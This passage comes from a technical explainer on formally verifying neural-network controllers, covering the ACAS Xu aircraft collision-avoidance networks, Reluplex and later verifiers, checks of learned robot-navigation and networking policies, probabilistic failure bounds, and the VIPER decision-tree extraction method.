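A convergence theorem describes training in general, so it can't show what a particular trained network will do in a given situation. Researchers can instead analyse the trained network directly, since its weights no longer change. The best-known test case is an early prototype of ACAS Xu, a collision avoidance system for unmanned aircraft.

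### From a table of scores to 45 networks

ACAS Xu protects one aircraft, the ownship, from another, the intruder. Once a second it issues one of five advisories: "clear of conflict", or a weak or strong turn to the left or right. A weak turn changes the heading by 1.5° per second and a strong turn by 3°.

The designers modelled encounters as a partially observable Markov decision process. They computed a score for every state and advisory by dynamic programming, which solves the Bellman equation using known transition probabilities. *Policy Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, by Julian, Lopez and colleagues, describes the resulting table, in which each state combines the distance to the intruder, its bearing and relative heading, the two speeds, the time until the aircraft lose their vertical separation, and the previous advisory. The full table took up hundreds of gigabytes.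 Leaving out states where the scores vary smoothly reduced it to about 120 million states and 2 gigabytes, still a lot for an aircraft's computer.

Julian and his co-authors then fitted a neural network to the table, which reduced storage by another factor of 1,000. They first trained it to minimise ordinary squared error. Where the table called for a turn, this network chose the same turn only 72% to 74% of the time, because the best two scores are often close and a small error can reverse their order. Penalising errors more heavily when they favoured the wrong advisory raised agreement to between 90% and 94%. In 1.5 million simulated encounters, the network did better than the table on the chosen measures of safety and performance.

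A later version replaced this network with 45 smaller ones, one for each combination of five previous advisories and nine values of the time to loss of vertical separation. Each has five inputs, six hidden layers of 50 units, five outputs and about 13,000 weights. Lower scores are better, so the system issues the advisory with the lowest score.

The ACAS Xu networks were trained on fixed targets from a finished table, not by Q-learning, so the instability of bootstrapping could not arise. But they have the same form as a deep Q-network, with one output per action. A verifier works from the weights, however they were trained, so the same tools also apply to networks trained by Q-learning. ACAS Xu also has the advantage that the table provides a reference for what each network should output.

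### How a verifier works

To check a step-wise property, a verifier negates the condition on the outputs and searches the input set for a counterexample. If it proves that none exists, the property holds for every input in the set, even if the set is infinite.

The difficulty comes from the rectifier units, or ReLUs. A ReLU computes max(0, z), so it passes on a positive input unchanged (the active case) and outputs 0 otherwise (the inactive case). The rest of the network computes weighted sums. If we know which case applies to each ReLU, the outputs are linear functions of the inputs, and linear programming can quickly find a counterexample or rule one out. But 300 ReLUs have 2³⁰⁰ combinations of cases, or about 10⁹⁰.

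Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Reluplex*, use a network with one input x and two ReLUs as their running example:

h₁ = max(0, x)

h₂ = max(0, −x)

y = h₁ + h₂

Suppose y is the score for "clear of conflict", and the property to prove is that y is at most 1.5 whenever x is between −1 and 1. The verifier searches for an x in this range that gives y > 1.5.

Verification can start with bound propagation, which passes ranges of values through the network layer by layer. Since x lies between −1 and 1, each ReLU outputs something between 0 and 1, so y lies between 0 and 2. This range is an over-approximation, which means it contains every possible output but also some impossible ones. No input gives y = 2, because h₁ reaches 1 only at x = 1 and h₂ only at x = −1.

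An over-approximated output set proves safety only if it doesn't touch the unsafe set. Here the range from 0 to 2 includes unsafe values above 1.5, so the result is inconclusive. The verifier can then split on the first ReLU:

- If h₁ is active, x is between 0 and 1. Then −x is never positive, so h₂ is 0 and y = x, which is at most 1.
- If h₁ is inactive, x is between −1 and 0. Then h₁ is 0 and y = −x, which is again at most 1.

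Neither case allows y > 1.5, so the property holds. Two ReLUs have four combinations of states, but one split was enough because it also determined the state of h₂. If the property had been that y is at most 0.5, the first case would have produced a counterexample such as x = 0.75.

Better bounds can make the split unnecessary. For z between −1 and 1, max(0, z) is at most (z + 1)/2. This gives h₁ ≤ (x + 1)/2 and h₂ ≤ (1 − x)/2. Adding the two gives y ≤ 1, because x cancels out. Many newer verifiers use linear bounds like these. In larger networks these bounds are also too loose for some queries, so the verifiers split the problem into parts and compute new bounds for each part, a method called branch and bound.

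### Why some queries take so long

Katz and colleagues also showed that this kind of verification is NP-complete. Their argument turns 3-SAT, a standard hard problem, into a question about a network. A 3-SAT problem asks whether some choice of true and false values satisfies a list of clauses, each with three alternatives, such as "a or b or not c". With 1 for true and 0 for false, a single ReLU can evaluate a clause:

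1 − max(0, 1 − q₁ − q₂ − q₃)

This is 1 if at least one of the three alternatives is 1, and 0 if all are 0. For "not c", the network uses 1 − c. The n clauses add up to n exactly when all of them are true, so deciding whether the output can reach n means solving the 3-SAT problem. If P ≠ NP, no verifier can answer all such questions efficiently.

The construction has to exclude fractional inputs to the network, but the extra term that Katz and colleagues add for this allows an input of 0.5. Requiring x − max(0, 2x − 1) to be 0 works instead, because for x from 0 to 1 this expression is 0 only when x is 0 or 1.

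NP-completeness concerns the worst case. The practical question is how many splits a verifier needs for the networks and properties that people care about.

### What Reluplex proved

Reluplex extends the simplex method, a standard algorithm for linear programming. It represents each ReLU by two variables, one for its input and one for its output, and lets their values temporarily violate the ReLU relation while it searches for a solution. It repairs these violations one at a time and splits on a ReLU only after repairing it five times. It also tightens the bounds on all variables during the search, and after splits on about 10% of the ReLUs, these bounds often settled all the others.

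Katz and colleagues first compared Reluplex with five general-purpose solvers on eight simple queries. The best of the five solved three within the four-hour limit. Reluplex solved all eight, none of which took more than 93 seconds. They then checked ten properties of the ACAS Xu networks, with these results:

| Property | Networks | Result | Total hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Distant, much slower intruder: the score for "clear of conflict" stays below a limit | 45 | 41 proved, 4 timed out | 110 |
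| 2. Same situation: "clear of conflict" never has the worst score | 36 | 1 proved, 35 counterexamples | 23 |
| 3. Intruder close ahead and approaching: never "clear of conflict" | 42 | all proved | 7.8 |
| 4. Intruder close ahead, flying away more slowly than the ownship: never "clear of conflict" | 42 | all proved | 3.5 |
| 5. Intruder near and approaching from the left: "strong right" | 1 | proved | 5.4 |
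| 6. Intruder sufficiently far away: "clear of conflict" | 1 | proved | 50 |
| 7. Large vertical separation: never a strong turn | 1 | timed out | – |
| 8. Large vertical separation after "weak left": "weak left" or "clear of conflict" | 1 | counterexample | 11 |
| 9. Intruder nearby after "weak right": "strong left" | 1 | proved | 28 |
| 10. Intruder far away after "strong left": "clear of conflict" | 1 | proved | 5.5 |

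Reluplex proved 130 of the 171 queries, found counterexamples for 36 and left five undecided. The settled queries took about ten days of computing.

A counterexample shows that the network violates the property, but someone still has to decide whether the network or the property is wrong. The 35 counterexamples to property 2 were acceptable, because the networks have a strong bias towards repeating the previous advisory. The counterexample to property 8 was a real error, an input on which the network disagreed with the table. Simulations had already revealed the discrepancy, and the plan was to retrain the network.

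Rounding errors could also make these proofs wrong, a weakness that the Lean proofs of Q-learning's convergence don't share. Katz and colleagues proved that the Reluplex algorithm is sound and complete, but their program rounds numbers for speed. It monitors the accumulated rounding error and corrects it when it grows too large, though they acknowledge that this doesn't guarantee soundness.

### Verifiers in 2025 and 2026

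Newer verifiers are far faster. Researchers have compared them since 2020 in an annual competition, VNN-COMP. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* that three tools settled all 186 ACAS Xu queries with a limit of 116 seconds each. The set contains the ten original properties, with the first four now checked on all 45 networks. The tools proved that the property held in 139 queries and found counterexamples in the other 47. With the time limit, the whole set could take at most six hours, though on different hardware from that of 2017.

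One of the three, α,β-CROWN, won the competition. It combines linear bounds with branch and bound and runs on graphics processors. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports that α,β-CROWN also won in 2025, when seven tools competed on 25 benchmarks. The 2026 runner-up, Vibecheck, is "vibe-coded", meaning that people created it by prompting an AI model.

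The 2026 benchmarks include much larger networks than those of ACAS Xu:

| Benchmark | Parameters per network | Inputs | Queries settled by the best tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 5 | 186 of 186 |
| Predicting the remaining life of aircraft parts | 60,000 to 262,000 | 400 to 800 | 62 of 62 |
| Recognising indoor objects | 466,000 to 7.4 million | 5,376 | 99 of 100 |
| Classifying small photographs (CIFAR-100) | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 3,072 | 160 of 200 |
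| Generating road images and estimating distances from them | 500,000 to 68 million | 5 | 20 of 21 |

The number of parameters is a poor guide to how hard a query is. The road-image networks are the largest in the table, but they have only five inputs, which vary within a small range in each query. The α,β-CROWN team, which proposed the CIFAR-100 benchmark, also removed its easiest queries beforehand. α,β-CROWN settled 38 of the 60 image queries in another set, which one of the organisers selected to cover a range of difficulty.

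The size of the input set also affects how long a proof takes. In one of Katz and colleagues' tests, Reluplex took 6 seconds to prove that changes of up to 0.01 in the inputs could not alter an advisory. For changes of up to 0.1, the proof took four hours.

The Atari network has roughly 1.7 million weights, well within the range of sizes in the table. But a typical image query covers only slight changes to one picture, while a single ACAS Xu property can cover a wide range of encounters. It is also hard to define a set such as all screens on which the ball is about to pass the paddle.

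Verifiers can also give wrong answers. Ladner and colleagues counted 94 results from one leading tool, and one from the winner, that were incorrect or lacked a valid counterexample. To help detect errors, the competition includes 100 queries built from 3-SAT formulas with known answers. A longer-term goal is to require each tool to produce a proof that another program can check.

### From one advisory to a whole flight

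Proving a property of every individual advisory may not prevent a collision. Under Property 3, which was proved with Reluplex, the network advises a turn when an intruder is 1,500 to 1,800 feet ahead and flying towards the ownship, with both aircraft travelling at 960 feet per second or more. They approach each other at over 1,900 feet per second. Analyses of ACAS Xu count a horizontal distance below 500 feet at the same altitude as a collision. If the aircraft are already at the same altitude, they reach that distance in less than 0.7 seconds. A strong turn moves the ownship less than 20 feet sideways in that time, which is too little to avoid the collision.

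The turn has to come earlier, so a safety proof must cover the whole sequence of advisories and movements. In *Closed-Loop ACAS Xu Neural Network Verification*, Sheikhi and Bak (2023) add that the system switches between networks during a flight, because each advisory helps determine which network produces the next one. They also point out that a faster intruder can always cause a collision by continually turning towards the ownship. Any safety proof must therefore assume something about the intruder.

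### Searching backwards from collisions

Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, set out to prove that the whole system avoids collisions. They made assumptions that favour the system:

- The intruder flies straight at a constant speed.
- The ownship also keeps a constant speed, and follows each advisory immediately and exactly.
- The sensors are perfect.
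- Only the positions at one-second intervals count.

Real flights are harder, so the system should at least be safe under these conditions. Each flight starts with the aircraft more than 60,760 feet apart, beyond the system's range. The ownship flies at 100 to 1,200 feet per second and the intruder at up to 1,200.

Bak and Tran avoided the usual difficulties of network verification by rounding the positions, speeds and headings before they reach the network. A network with rounded inputs can receive only a finite number of different inputs, and one can simply run it on each. To limit the number of cases, they worked backwards from the collisions:

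1. Divide all possible collisions into about 1.27 million small sets, according to the positions, speeds, headings and last advisory, and whether the aircraft were at different altitudes beforehand.
2. For each set, calculate exactly where the aircraft must have been one second earlier.
3. Keep only the earlier states in which the network, given the rounded inputs, would have issued that last advisory.
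4. Repeat until no states are left or the search reaches a valid starting state.

If the search for every set runs out of states without reaching a starting state, the system with rounded inputs is safe. If a search does reach a starting state, the method simulates the flight from that state with the original networks and no rounding. If that flight is safe, the method repeats the search with finer rounding.

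The search found collisions in the original system, usually within a minute. In one of them, an intruder travelling at 1,100 feet per second approaches from behind the ownship, which is flying at only 114 feet per second and already moving clear of the intruder's path. The system causes the collision by advising the ownship to turn back into that path, and about a minute later the two aircraft are 254 feet apart.

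Another collision is probably caused by how the bearing is given to the networks. Shortly before the aircraft meet, the intruder's bearing passes from −180° to 180°. Both numbers mean "directly behind", but they are at opposite ends of the input range, and the advisory switches from "weak left" to "strong right".

When the aircraft are at the same altitude throughout, as in both of these flights, the system uses only five of the 45 networks. Reluplex had proved properties 3 and 4 for all five.

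Random simulation rarely finds such failures. Bak and Tran ran batches of 1.5 million flights, the number that Julian and colleagues had used, under the same favourable assumptions. A batch contained 17 collisions on average when both aircraft were at the same altitude, but only 0.07 when they started at different altitudes, so about 93% of batches with different starting altitudes would contain no collisions. In 150 million flights with different starting altitudes, the fastest ownship in any collision flew at 343 feet per second, whereas the backward search found a collision with an ownship flying at 964 feet per second.

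Many of the collisions involved a slow ownship and a fast intruder, so Bak and Tran also restricted the ownship to speeds between 1,000 and 1,200 feet per second and proved the system with rounded inputs safe under that restriction. The proof covered 3.7 million sets of collisions and took 32 minutes. It applies to an aircraft only if its system rounds positions to 250 feet, speeds to 50 feet per second and headings to 1.5°. The proof failed for ownship speeds between 950 and 1,000 feet per second, the range in which they found the collision at 964 feet per second.

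Rounding works here because the networks have only five inputs. The number of possible combinations of rounded values grows exponentially with the number of inputs, so the method would be impractical for images. In 2023, Sheikhi and Bak judged that verification without rounding was still infeasible over the full range of speeds and positions.

### Imperfect networks in a safe system

By contrast, a 2020 study of ACAS sXu, a related system for small unmanned aircraft, found networks with local errors in a system that was provably safe. In *Towards Verification of Neural Networks for Small Unmanned Aircraft Collision Avoidance*, Irfan, Julian and colleagues trained 50 networks on an early version of the ACAS sXu table. They selected regions of the input space where the table gives a single advisory, and used a verifier to measure how much of each region the network provably got right. They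 checked about 1% of the regions for 45 of the networks. The median network was right in 99.66% of the volume checked, and the worst in only 67%.

To analyse whole flights, researchers divided the possible states into 34.6 million cells. For each cell, a verifier determined which advisories the network might give anywhere inside it. The researchers then calculated which cells the aircraft could reach one second later, and repeated the calculation for each further second. No collision cell was reachable, and the aircraft were always at least 1,000 feet apart horizontally when they reached the same altitude. A wrong advisory in part of a cell need not cause a collision, because the system issues a new advisory every second.

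This method over-approximates what can happen, so it has the same limitation as the ranges in the two-ReLU example. An earlier attempt with 6.9 million larger cells was too coarse to rule out a collision. The same analysis of the original table guaranteed a separation of only 781 feet, so replacing the table with networks did not weaken the guarantee.

The safety proof assumes that the ownship flies at exactly 186 feet per second and the intruder at 142, and that the intruder doesn't turn. If the turn rates of both aircraft can be off by up to 0.1° per second, the guaranteed separation falls to 819 feet. At 0.2° it is 475 feet, below the required 500, so the proof fails, although the system may still be safe.

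The two studies are compatible, and not only because they examined different networks. Bak and Tran also tested the ACAS Xu networks at fixed speeds of 200 feet per second for the ownship and 185 for the intruder, and took about a minute to prove that the version with rounded inputs was safe. They found the collisions when they allowed the full range of speeds.

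## Robot navigation: checking 780 networks that had passed their tests

In *Verifying Learning-Based Robotic Navigation Systems* (2022), Amir, Corsi and colleagues checked 780 networks that had learned to steer a small robot by trial and error, unlike the ACAS Xu networks, which copied a finished table. A third of the 780 were trained with a form of deep Q-learning. All had done well in training, but 778 violated at least one of six basic requirements.

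### The robot and its networks

The robot is a Turtlebot 3, a wheeled research robot about 18 cm wide. Seven laser beams, spaced 30° apart, measure the distance to the nearest obstacle up to one metre away. The robot has no map, but it receives the direction and distance of its target. These two values and the seven laser readings are the network's nine inputs. The network has two hidden layers of 16 ReLUs each and three outputs, one for each action: move forward 5 cm, turn left 30° on the spot, or turn right 30° on the spot.

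Training took place in a simulator. The robot earned a reward for getting closer to the target and a further +1 for reaching it. It lost 1 for a collision and a little for every step. Amir and colleagues used three learning algorithms:

- Double DQN, the version of deep Q-learning that reduces overestimation.
- Reinforce, which adjusts the probability of each action directly and doesn't estimate action values.
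- PPO, which also adjusts the policy directly, but uses a second network to estimate values and limits how far each update can change the policy.

For each algorithm, Amir and colleagues used 52 random seeds and kept five networks per seed, saved after different amounts of training, for a total of 260 networks per algorithm. Each network had reached its target in at least 96% of runs during training. Reinforce and PPO produce policies that act partly at random, so for the checks the researchers made every network take the action with the highest output.

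### Turning requirements into queries

Three of the six properties concern collisions. The first is that the robot should not move forward when an obstacle is right in front of it and it has room to turn. To check this, a verifier searches for nine inputs that meet all of the following conditions:

- The forward beam reads between 0.135 and 0.185 metres. The robot's own body takes up the first 0.135.
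- Each of the other six beams reads between 0.2 and 1 metre, so the robot can turn.
- The target is in any direction, at least 0.2 away on the network's scale from 0 to 1.
- The output for "forward" exceeds the outputs for "left" and "right" by more than a margin m.

If such inputs exist, the network violates the property, and the robot will hit the obstacle within two steps. The other two collision properties are the same, except that the obstacle is in the beam 30° to the left or right of the forward beam.

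The remaining three properties rule out endless turning. If the robot turns right and then immediately left, it is back where it started, with the same readings, and because the network is deterministic, it will repeat the two turns forever. A query for this loop needs to cover only two consecutive decisions. A query for a loop in which the robot keeps turning the same way needs to cover twelve, since twelve 30° turns make a full circle.

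The verifier also needs a rule for how the readings change between decisions. Amir and colleagues kept this rule simple by choosing a turning angle equal to the angle between adjacent beams. If the readings from left to right are l₁ to l₇ and the robot turns right, the next readings are l₂ to l₈, and only l₈ is new.

### What the verifier found

Amir and colleagues ran all 4,680 queries with Marabou, a successor to Reluplex. The table gives the number of networks, out of 260 per algorithm, that violated each property, with the number of queries Marabou left undecided in brackets.

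| Property | Double DQN | Reinforce | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forward collision | 248 | 254 | 197 |
| Left collision | 259 | 255 | 196 |
| Right collision | 258 | 252 | 207 |
| Alternating turns forever | 260 | 145 | 214 (1) |
| Turning left forever | 56 (127) | 5 (70) | 26 (36) |
| Turning right forever | 56 (143) | 120 (43) | 30 (32) |

Of the 780 networks, 752 violated at least one collision property: all 260 trained with Double DQN, 256 with Reinforce and 236 with PPO. Only two networks, both trained with PPO, satisfied all the collision properties and the three loop properties.

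The collision queries usually took seconds and the two-step queries minutes. The twelve-step queries usually took hours, and 29% of them hit the 12-hour limit. For Double DQN, more than half of the twelve-step queries remained undecided, so the true number of violations may be much higher.

A network can have a 96% success rate and still fail these checks, because training covers only some situations and a single bad combination of readings counts as a violation. Some failures depend on small details of the surroundings. In one simulated example, the robot alternated between left and right turns forever, but when Amir and colleagues added an obstacle 30° to its left, it broke out of the loop and reached the target.

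They also ran networks on a physical robot and report that the flawed ones did collide and get stuck in loops. They don't give the number of trials or say how many of the counterexamples they reproduced, so the trials show that such failures can happen outside the simulator, but not how often.

The study doesn't show that Double DQN is always the least safe of the three algorithms. Double DQN's replay buffer held only 5,000 transitions, compared with a million in the Atari work, and other settings might have changed the ranking. PPO also did worse than Reinforce on alternating turns.

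### Choosing between networks

The 780 networks looked equally good by their success rates, so Amir and colleagues used the checks to choose between them. They then compared how cautiously the two that passed steered the robot, because a robot that keeps too far from obstacles takes long detours and may never reach a target next to one.

To measure caution, they placed an obstacle straight ahead in an otherwise clear space and used the verifier to check whether the network could ever choose "forward". They repeated the check at different distances until they knew to within a centimetre where the answer changed. One surviving network could move forward when the obstacle was just over 0.42 metres away, while the other never did so at less than 0.88 metres. The first is the better choice if short routes matter.

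### What a pass proves

Passing all six checks is weaker evidence of safety than it sounds, partly because of the margin m. The three algorithms produce outputs on very different scales, so Amir and colleagues set a separate margin for each one, at a level that 75% of sampled decisions fell below. A PPO network, for which the margin was 4.8, passes a collision check even if it drives at an obstacle, as long as its output for "forward" is less than 4.8 above the next highest. The margin therefore makes the counterexamples more convincing but the passes less so. Amir and colleagues used a smaller margin for the loop properties, dividing it by the number of steps.

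The collision queries also leave out some dangerous positions. When the robot faces a flat wall, the beams 30° to either side read about 15% more than the forward beam. If the wall is 14 cm away, those beams read about 16 cm, which is below the 20 cm that the query requires, so the query doesn't apply. It also doesn't apply at 19 cm, because the forward reading is above 18.5 cm. A network could therefore pass all three collision checks and still move the robot from 19 cm to 14 cm and then into the wall.

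Other hazards do not show up in the network's inputs. Neighbouring beams are almost 10 cm apart at a distance of 18 cm, so a thin table leg can stand between them undetected. No property of the network alone can therefore rule out a collision with the leg.

None of the six properties requires the robot to reach its target, so it could drive around the same block of obstacles forever without violating any of them. Amir and colleagues would have preferred to check for progress towards the target, but they couldn't express this as a query without a map.

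### More training and a faster search

Further training sometimes made a network violate a property it had previously satisfied. Amir and colleagues counted how often this happened among the five networks from each seed, for each of the two twelve-step properties. Out of 104 opportunities per algorithm (52 seeds and two properties), it happened 21 times with Double DQN, 10 times with Reinforce and once with PPO. PPO's low count is consistent with its limit on the size of each update. A proof for one version of a network does not apply to the next, so every round of training requires a new check.

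Amir and colleagues then tested whether a faster method could replace the verifier. A gradient attack starts from one input and changes it step by step in the direction that most increases the output for the wrong action. They ran such an attack for 40 steps on every network and collision property, starting from the middle of each input range:

| Algorithm | Violations found by the verifier | Found by the attack |
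|---|---|---|
| Double DQN | 765 | 405 |
| Reinforce | 761 | 671 |
| PPO | 600 | 345 |

The attack missed a third of the violations overall. More starting points might have helped it find more of them, but only the verifier could prove that 214 of the collision queries had no violation.

### Copying the network once per step

The twelve-step queries took so long because the verifier has to check all twelve decisions together, which it does by joining twelve copies of the network into one. The robot's network has 32 ReLUs, so the combined network has 384. The worst-case number of combinations therefore rises from 2³², about four billion, to 2³⁸⁴, about 10¹¹⁵.

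This technique comes from earlier work on computer networks. Kazak, Barrett and colleagues (2019), in *Verifying Deep-RL-Driven Systems*, introduced a tool called Verily, which they describe as the first for formally verifying deep reinforcement learning. Its successor is whiRL, which Eliyahu, Kazak and colleagues (2021) present in *Verifying Learning-Augmented Systems*. Both tools search for a sequence of k states such that:

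- the first state is a possible starting state;
- each later state can follow from the one before, given the network's decision;
- at least one of the states is bad.

This method is called bounded model checking. If the search finds nothing, no run of up to k states contains a bad state, but longer runs might. To check that something good eventually happens, the tools instead search for a loop that never reaches a good state.

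The second condition is a model of the environment. An exact model is often too complicated, so Eliyahu and colleagues use an over-approximation, which includes some transitions that can't happen. Someone therefore has to check that a counterexample doesn't depend on any of these impossible transitions.

Both groups tested learned controllers for three tasks. Pensieve chooses the picture quality for each few seconds of a video stream. DeepRM assigns computing jobs to a cluster of machines. Custard and its successor Aurora control congestion by deciding how fast a computer should send data over the internet. These controllers suit verification because they are small and their inputs have clear meanings. Aurora, for example, has 48 ReLUs, and its 30 inputs are three measurements from each of the last ten intervals. After each decision, new measurements replace the oldest ones, so most of the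 next input is already known.

Verily found no violation in Custard for the one property that Kazak and colleagues checked, but it found several in the other two systems. One requirement was that Pensieve choose high definition when the viewer's buffer is nearly full and recent downloads were fast. The verifier couldn't handle the nonlinear relation between download time and speed, so Kazak and colleagues fixed the download times in 160 different ways and ran a query for each. The queries took about 40 seconds each and revealed violations, including 55 in which Pensieve chose the lowest quality.

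Using whiRL, Eliyahu and colleagues showed that Pensieve could make this bad choice repeatedly. For every k from 2 to 8, they found a short video that Pensieve would stream at the lowest quality from the second segment to the end, although every segment downloaded quickly. The opposite mistake, streaming at higher quality throughout when downloads are slow, didn't occur for any k in that range. They suspect the difference arises because the reward penalises interruptions heavily.

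They also tested whether longer training would help. The properties that the finished Aurora satisfied already held after the first of seven training episodes, and the others never held. If a violation comes from the reward, more training on the same reward is unlikely to remove it.

These findings apply to the verified versions of the systems, which sometimes differ from the originals. Custard and Aurora used activation functions that the verifier didn't support, so the researchers retrained both with ReLUs. Some systems also have hand-written rules that override the network in certain situations, and the researchers left those rules out of the queries.

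### From a few steps to all time

The checks on Aurora show both the limits of bounded model checking and a way past them. When at least half of the data it sends is lost, Aurora should eventually slow down, but whiRL found a case in which it kept its rate unchanged despite heavy losses. Eliyahu and colleagues looked for a loop in which this could continue forever and found none for k up to 8. The queries took seconds for k up to 3 and hours for 7 and 8. Those for 9 and 10 reached the 24-hour limit.

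In *Towards Scalable Verification of Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Amir, Schapira and Katz (2021) used a method called k-induction to prove that, as long as heavy losses continue, Aurora must reduce its sending rate at least once in every five decisions. They searched for five consecutive decisions without a reduction, starting from any history of heavy losses, whether or not Aurora could ever reach it. After about 4.5 hours, they had proved that no such sequence exists. Any infinite run of heavy losses can be divided into groups of five decisions, so this single finite query covers every such run.

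If the search had found a sequence, the result would have been inconclusive, because the sequence might start from a history that never arises. The next step would have been to try a larger k.

A related method proves that something bad never happens by using an invariant, a set of states that the system can't leave once inside. If the set contains every starting state and no bad state, the system never reaches a bad state. The top two cells of the corridor form an invariant for the agent that shuttles between them, so checking two moves is enough to prove that it never leaves.

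The same tool, whiRL 2.0, showed that a flaw in DeepRM extended beyond the counterexamples already found. DeepRM should wait when every processor is busy, but earlier queries had found cases in which it tried to start a job instead. Amir, Schapira and Katz removed the inputs that describe how busy the machines are, so that the verifier could treat all levels of use at once. The verifier then proved within seconds that, whenever the queue is full of identical jobs, DeepRM prefers starting the second job to waiting, and so never waits, however busy the machines are.

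### The need for a model of the environment

A proof about all future behaviour also depends on assumptions about the environment. The Aurora proof assumes only that new measurements show heavy losses and short delays, and that older measurements move along by one place. A corresponding proof that Pensieve won't keep choosing higher quality when downloads are slow took about 20 minutes and relies on the stronger assumption that each four-second segment takes between 4 and 15 seconds to download.

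The robot is harder to model because all seven of its readings can change when it moves forward, in ways that depend on the shape of the surroundings. When it turns on the spot, six of the seven next readings are already known, so Amir and colleagues checked only loops in which the robot stays in one place. A proof that it never collides would need a model of the rooms it drives through, including anything that moves in them.

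Marzari and colleagues list this among the main open problems. Most methods assume that the environment's behaviour is known or closely approximated, but real systems face disturbances and changing conditions. They also point out that multi-step verification has no standard set of test problems, so tools are hard to compare as VNN-COMP does for single decisions.

### Bounding the probability of failure

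When an environment is random, the useful question is how likely a failure is. *Probabilistic Guarantees for Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Bacci and Parker, 2020) answers it for two deep Q-networks, one that balances a pendulum and one that plays CartPole. Each network has three layers of 64 units. The physics is known exactly, but with probability 0.2 an action happens twice instead of once.

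There are infinitely many starting states, so Bacci and Parker group them into boxes, each with a range for every variable. Their method, MOSAIC, then works as follows:

1. Use branch and bound to split each box into parts in which the network always takes the same action.
2. Use the physics to calculate a new box that contains every state the action can lead to. Do this once for the normal action and once for the repeated one.
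3. Continue for seven steps. The result is a finite Markov decision process whose states are boxes.
4. Calculate the highest probability of reaching a failure, assuming the worst about where in each box the system is.

The boxes over-approximate the reachable states, so the result is an upper bound on the true probability of failure. Splitting the starting boxes into smaller ones tightens the bound.

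The bound was zero for a large part of the pendulum's starting states, which means the pendulum can't fail within seven steps from those states even if every action happens twice. The calculation took about 50 minutes with up to 225,000 boxes, while CartPole took 30 minutes with about 75,000.

Seven steps is short compared with the training episodes, which lasted up to 1,000 steps. The boxes tend to grow and multiply with each step, so longer proofs quickly require much more computation. *Verified Probabilistic Policies for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Bacci and Parker, 2022) later extended the approach to policies that choose their actions at random.

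### How much of the input space is unsafe?

A yes-or-no check classified 752 of the 780 robot networks as unsafe. *Designing Control Barrier Function via Probabilistic Enumeration for Safe Reinforcement Learning Navigation* (2025) points out that this verdict does not distinguish a network with a single small unsafe region from one with violations everywhere. Finding all the unsafe inputs would show a developer which network is worse and where it needs more training.

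Finding them exactly is even harder than finding one. The problem is #P-hard, which means it is at least as hard as counting all the solutions of a 3-SAT problem. Approximate methods give up some precision for speed. Marzari and colleagues compare several of them on a network for vertical collision avoidance between aircraft (VCAS) and on one that steers an aircraft back into formation:

| Task | Method | Share of the unsafe region found | Error | Time |
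|---|---|---|---|---|
| VCAS | Exact | 100% | 0 | 6,352 s |
| VCAS | PREMAP | 90.8% | 0 | 12.8 s |
| VCAS | ε-ProVe | 90.5% | 0.02% | 0.65 s |
| Formation flight | PREMAP | 78.7% | 0 | 656 s |
| Formation flight | ε-ProVe | 85.0% | 0.3% | 260 s |
| Formation flight | RF-ProVe | 90.1% | 0.3% | 66 s |

ε-ProVe and RF-ProVe use random samples, which makes them fast but allows a small error. On VCAS, ε-ProVe was almost 10,000 times as fast as the exact method. It also missed about a tenth of the unsafe region, so a robot or aircraft that avoided only the listed regions could still run into the rest.

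*Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks via Efficient Probabilistic Hull Generation* (2026) describes a method that avoids sampling error. It divides the input space into boxes and uses a verifier to label each one safe, unsafe or unknown. The user supplies a probability distribution for the inputs. If the safe boxes have a total probability of 95% and the unsafe ones 1%, the probability of a safe decision must be between 95% and 99%. Splitting the unknown boxes narrows the range. The method proves both limits, but only for the distribution the user chose.

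That choice matters for all of these methods. A network may be wrong in only 0.1% of its input space and still fail often if the robot spends much of its time there.

Networks with memory make the problem worse, because their decisions also depend on an internal state that summarises what they have seen. Many internal states could never arise, and including them would distort the result. In *Probabilistic Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks for Single and Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Marzari and Marchesini (2026) therefore run the policy, record the internal states it produces, and train a classifier to recognise plausible ones. They then sample from these and estimate how many lead to a violation.

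The user chooses the maximum error and the confidence level. About 26,500 independent samples are enough, by a standard inequality, to estimate a proportion to within one percentage point with 99% confidence, however large the network is. The estimate in this method also depends on how well the classifier separates possible states from impossible ones.

These estimates concern single decisions. *Scenario Generation for Risk-Aware Reinforcement Learning with Probably Approximately Safe Guarantees* (2026) applies the same idea to whole runs. The method samples runs and labels each one safe or unsafe. From these it calculates upper and lower bounds on the probability that a run becomes unsafe, and the region of the state space where each bound holds. It then uses the difference between the two regions to make the policy more robust. Like any bounds from samples, these hold with high confidence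 and only for starting states drawn in the same way as the sampled ones.

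## VIPER: replacing the network with a decision tree that can be checked

Checking a network directly can take hours, as with the robot's twelve-step queries. Policy extraction instead trains a simpler policy to imitate the network, which a verifier can check and a developer can use in the network's place. Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama developed VIPER, which extracts decision trees, in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction* (2018). They proved that one of their trees never loses a simplified version of Pong, but the proof doesn't apply to the network it imitates.

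### Why trees are easier to check

A decision tree picks an action through a series of yes-or-no tests, each of which compares one input with a fixed number. Every series of answers ends at a leaf. Each leaf therefore covers a box, meaning a range for each input, and the tree picks the same action everywhere in that box. A tree with 769 nodes has 385 leaves, so a verifier has 385 boxes to consider, compared with 2³⁰⁰ possible cases for an ACAS Xu network.

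Robustness is easy to calculate because each leaf of the tree covers a box of states. Suppose the tree chooses "up" when the ball is at height 48 and the paddle is at height 33. One of its "down" leaves covers all states with the ball above 50 and the paddle below 30. To reach that leaf, the ball's height must change by 2 and the paddle's by 3, so a disturbance that changes each input by less than 3 can't lead there. Repeating this calculation for every leaf with a different action and taking the smallest result gives the exact size a disturbance must reach to change the decision.

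Getting a good tree is difficult. Bastani and colleagues tried an existing method that trains a tree policy by reinforcement learning on cart-pole, the pole-balancing task. After 200,000 runs, the tree averaged 104 points out of 200, while trees that imitated a trained network reached 200.

### How VIPER builds a tree

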